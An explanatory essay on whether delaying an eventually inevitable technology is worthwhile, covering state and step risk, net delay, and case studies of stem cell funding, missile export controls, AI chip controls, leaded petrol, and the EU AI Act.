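# The value of delaying a technology that will eventually be built anyway

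## Why would the date matter if the technology will be built anyway?

Delaying a technology means postponing its development or deployment without preventing it for good. Governments, companies and scientists have tried this with nuclear weapons, encryption, experiments on dangerous microbes and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They have used treaties, export controls, cuts in research money and voluntary pauses. Economists, philosophers and arms control specialists have written about what such delays are worth, and they all have to answer the objection that holding a technology back for a year or ten looks like wasted effort if it is coming anyway.

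The case for forgoing a technology permanently needs evidence that a ban can hold indefinitely, whereas the case for delay only needs the world to be better prepared at the later date, by enough to justify the wait. A law intended as a permanent ban may turn out to be only a delay. Canada prohibited margarine in 1886, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and the prohibition ended in 1949. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts it among the less successful attempts to control a technology, although it did delay margarine in Canada for decades.

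A restriction can also act at different stages. Development ends when a working capability exists somewhere, deployment begins when people put it to use, and spread is the growth in the number of people who have it. Sandberg gives an example of a restriction on each. A 1996 amendment slowed development by stopping US federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. A United Nations protocol in force since 1998 limits deployment by forbidding its parties to use lasers designed to blind people. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s were meant to limit spread, but largely failed because computer code travels easily.

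Delaying a technology's spread can be worthwhile even after it has been developed. The general principles of the atomic bomb did not stay secret, but controls on materials, processes and key components have limited the number of nuclear states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar case, a hypothetical biological weapon that at first requires special equipment and expertise. For several years, only people in one type of laboratory could make it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely would noticeably reduce the risk during that time, and others could prepare countermeasures before the average person could make the weapon.

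### What inevitability leaves open

The usual statement of inevitability is the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The reasoning is that leaving a line of research unfunded only delays the capability, because general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make the capability so easy to reach that a tiny effort succeeds, or someone will get there by an indirect route.

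Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work, or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere. Sandberg adds that the conjecture must be false if read strictly, since a civilisation with finite matter and time cannot build every possible machine. He finds this objection uninteresting. He cares about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that someone in it wanted, even if that was only one person or a small group.

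Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when a technology will be built. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. According to Sandberg, the workshops of Babbage's own time could probably have met the tolerances. No regulator imposed the delay of more than a century and a half. Sandberg uses the term "sleeping beauties" for known ideas that go undeveloped until they receive investment or effort, and he includes long-distance semaphore signalling among them. If neglect can delay a technology by generations, its date is not inevitable, even if its eventual arrival is.

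The conjecture also leaves open who builds the technology, what form it takes, and what defences exist by then. Bostrom says explicitly that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. He also points out that people may not use a capability they have.

Delaying something inevitable can be worthwhile in ordinary life as well. Suppose a patient needs a risky operation and will certainly have it. The surgeon now on duty has a 10 percent death rate for this operation. In three months, a surgeon with a 4 percent death rate will join the hospital. Meanwhile, the disease kills 1 percent of these patients a month. (The figures are invented.) A patient who waits has about a 3 percent chance of dying before the operation and then a 4 percent chance of dying in it. The total risk is roughly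 7 percent, so waiting is better than facing the 10 percent risk today. But if the disease killed 3 percent a month, the total risk of waiting would be about 12 percent, and the patient should have the operation now. Bostrom (2026) makes the same comparison for advanced AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Like a patient who waits for a better surgeon, a society that gets a technology later may be better prepared for it. Researchers may know more about how the technology goes wrong. Engineers may have protective equipment ready, and governments may have passed rules and trained inspectors to enforce them. The public may understand the danger well enough to respond sensibly. Different people may also control the technology, and they may be more or less careful than those who would have controlled it earlier.

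*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economics paper, models part of this with simple mathematics. In the model, the technology is in either a good or a bad state, and a bad state turns good at some rate as people build institutions and technical remedies. That rate falls or stays the same as the technology's scale grows, because harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is everywhere. Scaling slowly therefore leaves more time for repair and keeps the technology at a size where repair is faster.

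This improvement is not automatic. Bostrom's 2019 argument for delaying the riskiest developments depends on whether civilisation is, on the whole, becoming more capable of handling them. Delay could make things worse if institutions were decaying, or if a careful developer stopped while a careless rival carried on.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of crossing

Comparing dates requires a way to add up danger over time. The standard tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per month or year that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability that the harm happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

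At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the probability of harm within a year is a little below 12 percent, because each month's hazard applies only to the cases in which the harm has not yet happened. In general, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The difference from simple addition is small over one year, but over ten years the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent, where addition would give an impossible 120 percent. A monthly risk that looks tolerable can therefore become very large if it goes on long enough, whether it comes from the technology or from waiting.

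In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave two kinds of risk their usual names, state risk and step risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody works on deflecting them, one of a certain size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. Ordinary deaths from disease and old age are also a state risk. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, is the danger of crossing to a new capability, and it generally does not depend on how long the crossing takes. The surgical patient's disease was a state risk, and the operation was a step risk.

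Gan uses the same distinction for frontier AI. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues by the month. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows creates step hazard, which accrues per unit of capability gained. Spreading the same gains over more months therefore adds state hazard without changing step hazard. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If someone will eventually build the technology, the step hazard returns when development resumes.

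For example, suppose that crossing to some new capability carries a total step hazard of 0.30, and that each month on the way carries a state hazard of 0.01.

| How the crossing goes | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.30 | 34 percent |
| 24 months, extra year unused | 0.24 | 0.30 | 42 percent |
| 24 months, extra year halves the step hazard | 0.24 | 0.15 | 32 percent |

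The idle delay raises the chance of catastrophe. The well-used delay lowers it by only two percentage points, because the state hazard during the extra year offsets most of the reduction in step hazard. To break even, the extra year has to remove 0.12 of step hazard, two fifths of the original amount. The result is also sensitive to the state hazard. If that were 0.001 a month, the same well-used year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 27 percent to 16 percent.

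The distinction between state risks and step risks therefore gives no general verdict for or against delay. According to the EA Forum entry, there is reason to end state risks as soon as possible, other things being equal, but no presumption for or against postponing a step. The value of postponing it depends on what people do with the time, and how much protection a month of work provides is often the least known quantity. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the hazard. The separation between the two kinds of risk is also partly a modelling convenience. A developer in a hurry may skip tests, in which case a slower transition is itself safer, though only because the developer uses the added months for testing.

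### Changing the order of arrival

If delay is valuable because it allows preparation, people can also work on the preparation directly. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that no ban is fully effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence the rate of development and, to some extent, the sequence. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons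 for as long as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model is low-emission energy, which governments advanced to limit the harm from other technologies. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, like the chemicals that replaced those harmful to the ozone layer.

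Sandberg's account of the locks on American nuclear weapons suggests why it helps to have safety measures ready before a technology is deployed. Permissive action links, which prevent anyone without a code from arming a weapon, began to appear in the 1960s, when the weapons were already in service. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. Sandberg observes that late safety measures often turn out to be ineffective. However, the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) held that differential development can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

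The order in which technologies arrive is partly fixed, because a telescope needs clear glass and a telegraph needs electricity. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He writes that if vaccines had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. That claim is too strong, because a vaccine in Europe would have protected nobody in Mexico until someone carried it there and used it. His weaker point, that the order could have been different, seems right.

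Reordering also requires knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous, and people have a mixed record of predicting this. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors let him publish the work because they saw no value in it, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. But physicists could tell long before the first atomic bomb that it would be far more powerful than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks foresight works best when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when progress comes in small increments, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

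Advancing a protective technology requires only one willing funder, while holding back a dangerous one requires everyone able to build it to refrain. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40 percent, and with fifty laboratories it is 92 percent. Sandberg therefore puts more hope in accelerating protective technologies than in restraining dangerous ones, and he expects acceleration to meet less political resistance.

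Considering the order in which technologies arrive does not always favour delay. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help against other threats such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from similar premises but reaches a different conclusion for the near term. Because AI is probably the largest single step risk, another year of preparation may well lower the total risk, even if nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. The paper does not extend this argument to delays of centuries. Returns to safety research are likely to diminish, so at some point another year's reduction in AI risk would be smaller than the added risk of someone building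 another dangerous technology first. The two positions differ mainly on the empirical question of how much a year of preparation achieves.

Some dangers may remain even if defences are developed first. Bostrom (2019) accepts that a short delay can help even if every harmful technology will eventually be built. He also describes technologies for which adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or for which attack keeps the advantage even when both are fully mature. Against these, a head start for defence eventually stops helping. Delay still gives people more years before the harm, and time to put other remedies in place, such as policing or international agreements.

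## How much time does a restriction really gain?

Stopping one developer for three years seldom delays a technology by three years, because others keep working. Suppose the leading developer would finish in five years and its only rival in six. If a government stops the leader for three years, the leader will finish in year eight, but the rival, which works in another country, will still finish in year six. The net delay, meaning how much later the technology first arrives anywhere in the world because of the restriction, is therefore one year.

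The net delay is the time between the date the first developer would have finished without the restriction and the date the first finishes under it. If the leader would finish at time L, the stop lasts D years, and the rival finishes at time R under the restriction, the net delay is the smaller of D and R − L. Here D is 3 and R − L is 1, so the net delay is one year. Stopping the leader for ten years would not increase it, since the rival would still finish in year six, but would lengthen the rival's new lead from two years to nine.

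The rival's date may also change. If the rival has been copying the leader's results, it may need seven years once the leader stops producing them, which makes the net delay two years. People who claim that slowing American AI laboratories would also slow Chinese ones are assuming that the Chinese laboratories depend on American results in this way.

### How the gain leaks away

One reason the two-year gain can shrink is that few restrictions cover every developer. Each additional uncovered developer reduces the expected gain, even if it is no faster than the others on average, because the technology arrives as soon as any one of them finishes. Suppose each uncovered developer is equally likely to finish in year six or year eight, independently of the others. With one such developer, the average arrival date is year seven. With two, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one finishes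 in year six, so the average is year 6.5. With five, the average is just after year six, and the net delay has fallen from two years to about one.

Work can also move abroad. If the leader's engineers and investors join the rival, the rival may still finish in year six, even though it has nobody left to copy. Other work may continue in secret, and a leader that keeps going at half speed during the three years loses only a year and a half.

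Even if everyone complies, the leader may make up lost time afterwards. During a stop, tools get cheaper and research in neighbouring fields yields useful ideas, so the leader might later do its remaining five years of work in three. The AI version of this argument, the overhang objection, is that developers who pause will later advance in a sudden jump, using the computing power and methods that accumulated in the meantime.

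| What happens | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Year 5 | Year 6 | None |
| Leader stops for three years, rival unaffected | Year 8 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Leader stops, rival can no longer copy | Year 8 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Rival cannot copy, but the leader's staff join it | Year 8 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Rival cannot copy, but the leader works secretly at half speed | Year 6.5 | Year 7 | 1.5 years |
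| Rival cannot copy, but the leader catches up after the stop | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |

Nobody observes when a technology would have arrived without the restriction, so researchers have to estimate it, as they do when judging the effect of sabotage and strikes on nuclear sites. They have made better estimates for stem cells than for missiles or AI chips.

### Federal money for stem cell research

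In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because the cells came from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money. Many wanted new lines, partly because mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones.

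Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a National Institutes of Health review and counted separately how often papers from the United States and papers from elsewhere cited them each year. A fall in the American share could reflect the growth of science in other countries, so they made the same count for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that the policy did not cover. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. The change in the American share for RNA interference therefore served as an estimate of what would have happened in stem cells without the policy.

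On this measure, American stem cell output fell by about 51 percent in 2001 relative to output elsewhere, and by 59 percent in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The pattern was similar when Furman and colleagues used neighbouring papers in the same journals for comparison. The August announcement cannot explain most of the drop in 2001, since a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues count the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold, as part of the same shock.

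The recovery came largely from researchers who found other money or foreign partners. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities lost ground in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. The leading universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the privately funded research physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for. State money came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to fund projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone declined the most.

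These figures describe the American position in the field, but net delay depends on what the whole world produced. Furman and colleagues report no significant change in worldwide stem cell output relative to RNA interference. Because their model has a separate term for American papers, their worldwide figure is better read as describing papers from other countries. On that reading, research elsewhere did not visibly speed up to make up for the American loss, and the world produced less of this research for several years than it otherwise would have. The study had only 16 core papers, though, so it could easily have missed a modest increase abroad.

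Even a reliable count of papers would not show how much later a treatment arrived. A treatment may depend on a few crucial experiments, and the laboratories best placed to do them may have been the ones that recovered fastest. The estimated delay also depends on what the policy is compared with. The 2001 policy was the first under which federal grants actually paid for this research, so it was a restriction only compared with the more generous rules scientists had expected.

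### Missile parts and the Condor II

Export controls usually apply to a technology that already exists somewhere, so the time they gain should be measured by how much later a particular country obtains it. In April 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the parts and equipment for making them. A simple nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kilograms.

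The regime's purpose, according to its guidelines, was to reduce the risks of nuclear proliferation (quoted in Ozga, 1994, *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*). People who worked on it have described delay as one way of doing that. Richard Speier, drawing on his experience as one of its negotiators, writes in *Complementary or Competitive?* that a missile can contain hundreds of thousands of components that must all work the first time, so exporters need only withhold enough of them to "block or slow down" the programme.

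A technology arrives when the fastest developer finishes, so one developer the restriction doesn't cover can undo most of the delay. But a missile is ready only when its builders have every part they need, so controls on a few hard-to-get parts can delay the whole programme even if the rest are easy to buy.

Van Diepen (2018), in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, looks back on some 22 years of work on American missile policy and says the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) made missile programmes "more difficult, time-consuming, and costly" for the countries still pursuing them. Without it, Van Diepen says, the programmes of North Korea and Iran would have advanced faster. Van Diepen also credits the regime with helping to persuade other countries to give up such missiles or never to start, so delay was only part of what officials hoped to achieve.

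Supporters of restrictions often cite the Condor II, a missile designed to carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres, which Argentina began developing after losing the Falklands War in 1982. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Iraq agreed to provide just over three quarters of the money, Egypt acted as a middleman, and more than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed expertise. At first, the controls did not stop all outside help. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) describes how firms in several member countries kept supplying the project, which Argentina presented as a satellite launcher. More help came from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined.

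In 1988 a trial with a dummy missile revealed serious technical faults, and the missile never had a real flight test. That year American authorities also charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials. In 1989 Egypt left the project and Iraq withdrew its money. Prices in Argentina were rising by 40 percent a month, and one estimate put the cost of continuing alone at $6.6 billion or more. That September, American officials told President Carlos Menem that Argentina risked losing American credits if it carried on. A year later Menem told President George H. W. Bush that the programme had stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina had handed over the last missing parts that year and asked for access to sensitive American technology in return.

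Observers disagree about what ended the missile program. An American official told reporters in 1992 that its demise was "directly attributable" to the regime (Gomez 1992, *Official Notes Success of 1987 Missile Control Regime*). Bowen mainly credits the combination of the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, writing in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, argues that political change in Argentina and better relations in the region mattered at least as much, and that Iraq left to build its own missiles. NTI notes instead that Iraq's withdrawal coincided with the end of its war with Iran and a fall in oil prices, both of which had strained its finances.

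Because so much happened within about two years, nobody can say when Argentina would have had a working missile without the controls. But the programme relied on foreign parts and still had guidance faults when it ended, so even a short delay may have kept it unfinished until its money and political support ran out. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* describes one meaning of "buying time" in nonproliferation as slowing a weapons programme until other forces remove the demand for it.

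Demand remained in other countries. Sidhu argues in Arms Control Today that even the regime's most ardent supporters admit it did not significantly slow the programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Van Diepen's later remarks about Iran and North Korea contradict that, and Ozga lists delays in India's programme among the regime's successes. Sidhu adds that the embargo may have strengthened domestic support for these programmes, and that a second tier of missile suppliers emerged from them. None of these writers estimates the delay in years. They also have no comparison group like RNA interference, which here would be similar missile programmes that the controls did not affect.

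### AI chips and China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia can do as much computing as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The group expects this to rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

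Estimating how long a gap in computing power would take to close requires a growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an American site has ten times the capacity of China's Horinger site. If Horinger's capacity doubled every year, it would take a little over three years to reach the American site's present size. At the slower pace that Epoch AI projects for Horinger up to early 2028, it would take about five years. China could also build larger sites elsewhere.

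Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia's total computing advantage will fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The gap in computing per gigabyte also limits the value of smuggled memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing output.

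Smuggling finished Nvidia chips would avoid the weaknesses of Huawei's designs, but its scale is hard to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a scheme for identifying customers, or something similar, to learn how buyers evade the controls.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that Chinese factories could not supply as much computing power as three million of Nvidia's H200 chips before 2028 or 2029. Blocking American exports of that many chips to China in 2026 would therefore delay its access to that much computing power by two or three years or more, leaving smuggling aside. The delay to any particular AI capability could be much shorter, because developers can also improve their methods.

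Chinese developers are also using more domestic chips. DeepSeek has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips are beginning to be used for training too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. When they cannot get Western chips, they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

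The effect of the controls is hard to isolate. Huawei was behind Nvidia before 2022, so the controls did not create the whole gap. But without them, Chinese developers could have bought more Nvidia chips, and Huawei would have had fewer customers and less reason to improve its own chips. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips may therefore be partly a result of the controls. If so, the controls gain time now but lose some of it later, when Chinese suppliers are stronger than they would otherwise have been.

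The controls may also produce almost no net delay in the strict sense. The leading AI developers are American, so keeping chips from China does little to postpone the first arrival of a new capability anywhere. The controls can lengthen the American lead, which matters if the United States later restricts its own developers. In the original example, if export controls moved the rival's finishing date from year six to year eight, stopping the leader for three years would delay the technology by three years instead of one.

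## Is it better to hold a technology back early or late?

Even a delay of several years may come at the wrong time. A government that acts while a technology is new may not know what to restrict. If it waits for evidence of harm, industries and households may already depend on the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

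Croy (1996) recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could predict how it would affect air quality or social life. By the time such effects are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early or late. A government deciding when to act therefore has to judge for itself how fast evidence about a technology is accumulating and how fast dependence on it is growing.

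### How lead became hard to remove from petrol

Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. He studied a clear case of it, the lead that oil companies added to petrol. He co-wrote a 1984 paper on expert advice about lead in the environment and supervised McEvoy's doctoral thesis on ways to control it, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979).

Lead added to gasoline prevents knock, the premature burning of fuel that reduces an engine's power and can damage it. Researchers at General Motors first tried it in 1921. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* notes that other additives were already known, but the researchers believed lead would make more money. Abandoning lead would have been cheap then, because hardly any cars or refineries relied on it.

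Leaded petrol then allowed car makers to build higher-compression engines, which got more power from the fuel. Those engines needed knock-resistant fuel, and lead was a cheap way for refiners to supply it. By 1968, according to McEvoy's figures, American petrol additives used about 262,000 tons of lead a year, a fifth of the country's lead consumption. Removing the lead meant altering refineries, engines or both, so McEvoy analysed them as a single system. Companies that made the additive or had invested in using it also had reason to resist its removal.

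Evidence that everyday exposure to lead was harmful came slowly. Robert Kehoe, who had studied workers in the lead industry, held that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. British city dwellers typically had 10 to 25. In 1979 McEvoy thought the evidence of harm at such levels was still open to dispute, so nobody could calculate the benefit of removing lead. He proposed judging a control by how much it cost to lower blood lead by a given amount, and treating a cheap one as insurance. That same year, Herbert Needleman began to publish results from children's milk teeth. Sutton reports in Chemistry World that the more exposed children scored four points lower on IQ tests on average. The Lead Industries Association responded by asking Congress to abandon or delay its planned legislation.

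Besides harming children's health, lead in petrol disabled the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other exhaust pollution. Fuel companies still fought hard to keep it, according to Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol*. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Newell and Kerr (2003) studied American refineries from 1971 to 1995, as the government reduced the permitted amount of lead. They found evidence that tradable permits, which let refineries buy and sell the right to use lead, encouraged more efficient decisions about adopting replacement technology. Policy design can therefore reduce the cost of acting late, though this change still took many years.

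The early history of leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because scientists did foresee the danger. BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* describes how they urged the government to investigate when General Motors first proposed adding lead. Workers had already died making the additive. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson's warning that conditions would gradually "grow worse". The authorities had no proof of this and let sales go ahead. A few years' delay in the 1920s could have given scientists time to test Henderson's warning while refiners tried the alternatives.

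### Keeping decisions cheap to reverse

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He held that people choose new technologies without knowing all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. According to Croy, he meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and people can fix it quickly and at little expense.

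*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains Collingridge's related idea of control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. If nobody knows that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice is wrong. He also favoured having several technologies available, so that society does not rely on any one of them.

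Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners who fear shortages more than surpluses forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful, which seems to confirm the forecast. The circle makes expanding the existing system look safer than investing in efficiency or smaller, decentralised supply.

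Suppose a utility expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large station that takes ten years to build, or add a 100-megawatt unit every year. If demand stops growing after three years, the first plan leaves an unfinished station that nobody needs, while the second leaves three working units and the utility can stop building. But small units usually cost more per megawatt, so the utility pays extra for this flexibility.

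Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much ability to correct mistakes is worth having. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since they did not know they would need to do it. Future mistakes might also be trivial, and a project with an urgent goal, such as finding a cure for AIDS, may do better with a less flexible plan. Croy concludes that developers should pursue some correctable options, and that choosing well still requires some prediction.

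This is a good objection to replacing prediction entirely with correctability. But people can often tell, without knowing what might go wrong, that a decision would be hard to reverse. A power station that takes ten years to build is inflexible whatever happens to demand. Collingridge himself argued that people can judge flexibility from the system alone.

Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. He identified obstacles to changing course besides entrenchment. Competitors may all try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives, and experts working for large organisations may be too optimistic about the technologies those organisations favour. Genus and Stirling value his emphasis on openness, diversity and reversibility, but they criticise him for not explaining how to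 decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful interests. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and the need for rapid, large-scale action on problems such as climate change.

Small steps are also safe only if a small mistake stays small, and this limitation matters more for delay. If an engineered organism can spread by itself, releasing a little may be as irreversible as releasing a lot, so the time to be cautious is before the first release.

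### Does the law fall behind?

A related difficulty is that technology changes quickly while legislatures, agencies and courts adapt slowly, so the rules in force are often out of date. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert called this the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), its best-known treatment. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists several reasons for the lag, including that developers know more about their products than regulators do, that companies can pay more for talent, and that industry groups lobby against change.

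The pacing problem, in which a technology changes too fast for lawmakers, is easily confused with entrenchment. Leaded petrol was a case of entrenchment. The additive was much the same in 1970 as in 1925, but lawmakers faced disputed evidence and an industry with a great deal to lose.

Most evidence for the pacing problem comes from individual cases, which are hard to interpret because a lawmaker who sensibly waits for evidence will also be late. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, offers a broader review of about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He agrees that regulation often lags behind innovation. For example, Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. But regulation then caught up, and he judges that cleaner technology has roughly kept pace with growing environmental burdens.

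Parson finds that new technologies are easier to manage when they cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but regulators already understand many of the pollutants it emits. Regulators have had more trouble when scientists first had to discover how a technology causes harm, as in the 1970s, when scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone.

Knowledge is not always the deciding factor. Parson counts civilian nuclear power as a safety success, although Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of the dilemma. Its accidents are hard to predict, but the plants are few, their operators are technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone.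 This is a good answer to fears about safety, but it does not address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear stations are slow and expensive to build and expensive to abandon.

Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if nature is resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. A regulator can therefore be a few years late if people can repair the harm, but a technology that could do irreparable harm may need to be delayed until the regulator is ready.

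In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that "technology" is a poor target for regulation and that lawmakers should concentrate on adjusting the law as new technology changes what people do. Much existing law needs no adjustment. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether it is committed by letter or with a cloned voice. A rule aimed at a particular technique may miss the same harm done another way, and may also restrict harmless uses.

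Parson makes a similar point about broad labels such as "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence", each of which covers many activities with different risks. He writes that as researchers' methods advanced, they easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem cell research. A moratorium on a named technology has the same weakness, because developers may be able to continue with work just outside its definition.

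### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act illustrates most of these difficulties. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It also defined AI by a list of techniques so broad that it included statistical methods.

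Classifying systems by intended use works badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant. EU governments were already discussing such models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the models' rapid spread made them central to the negotiations. The final Act gave them a separate chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so carries extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act also replaced the list of techniques with a more general definition.

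| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, postpones the high-risk duties |
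| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products that already need safety checks |

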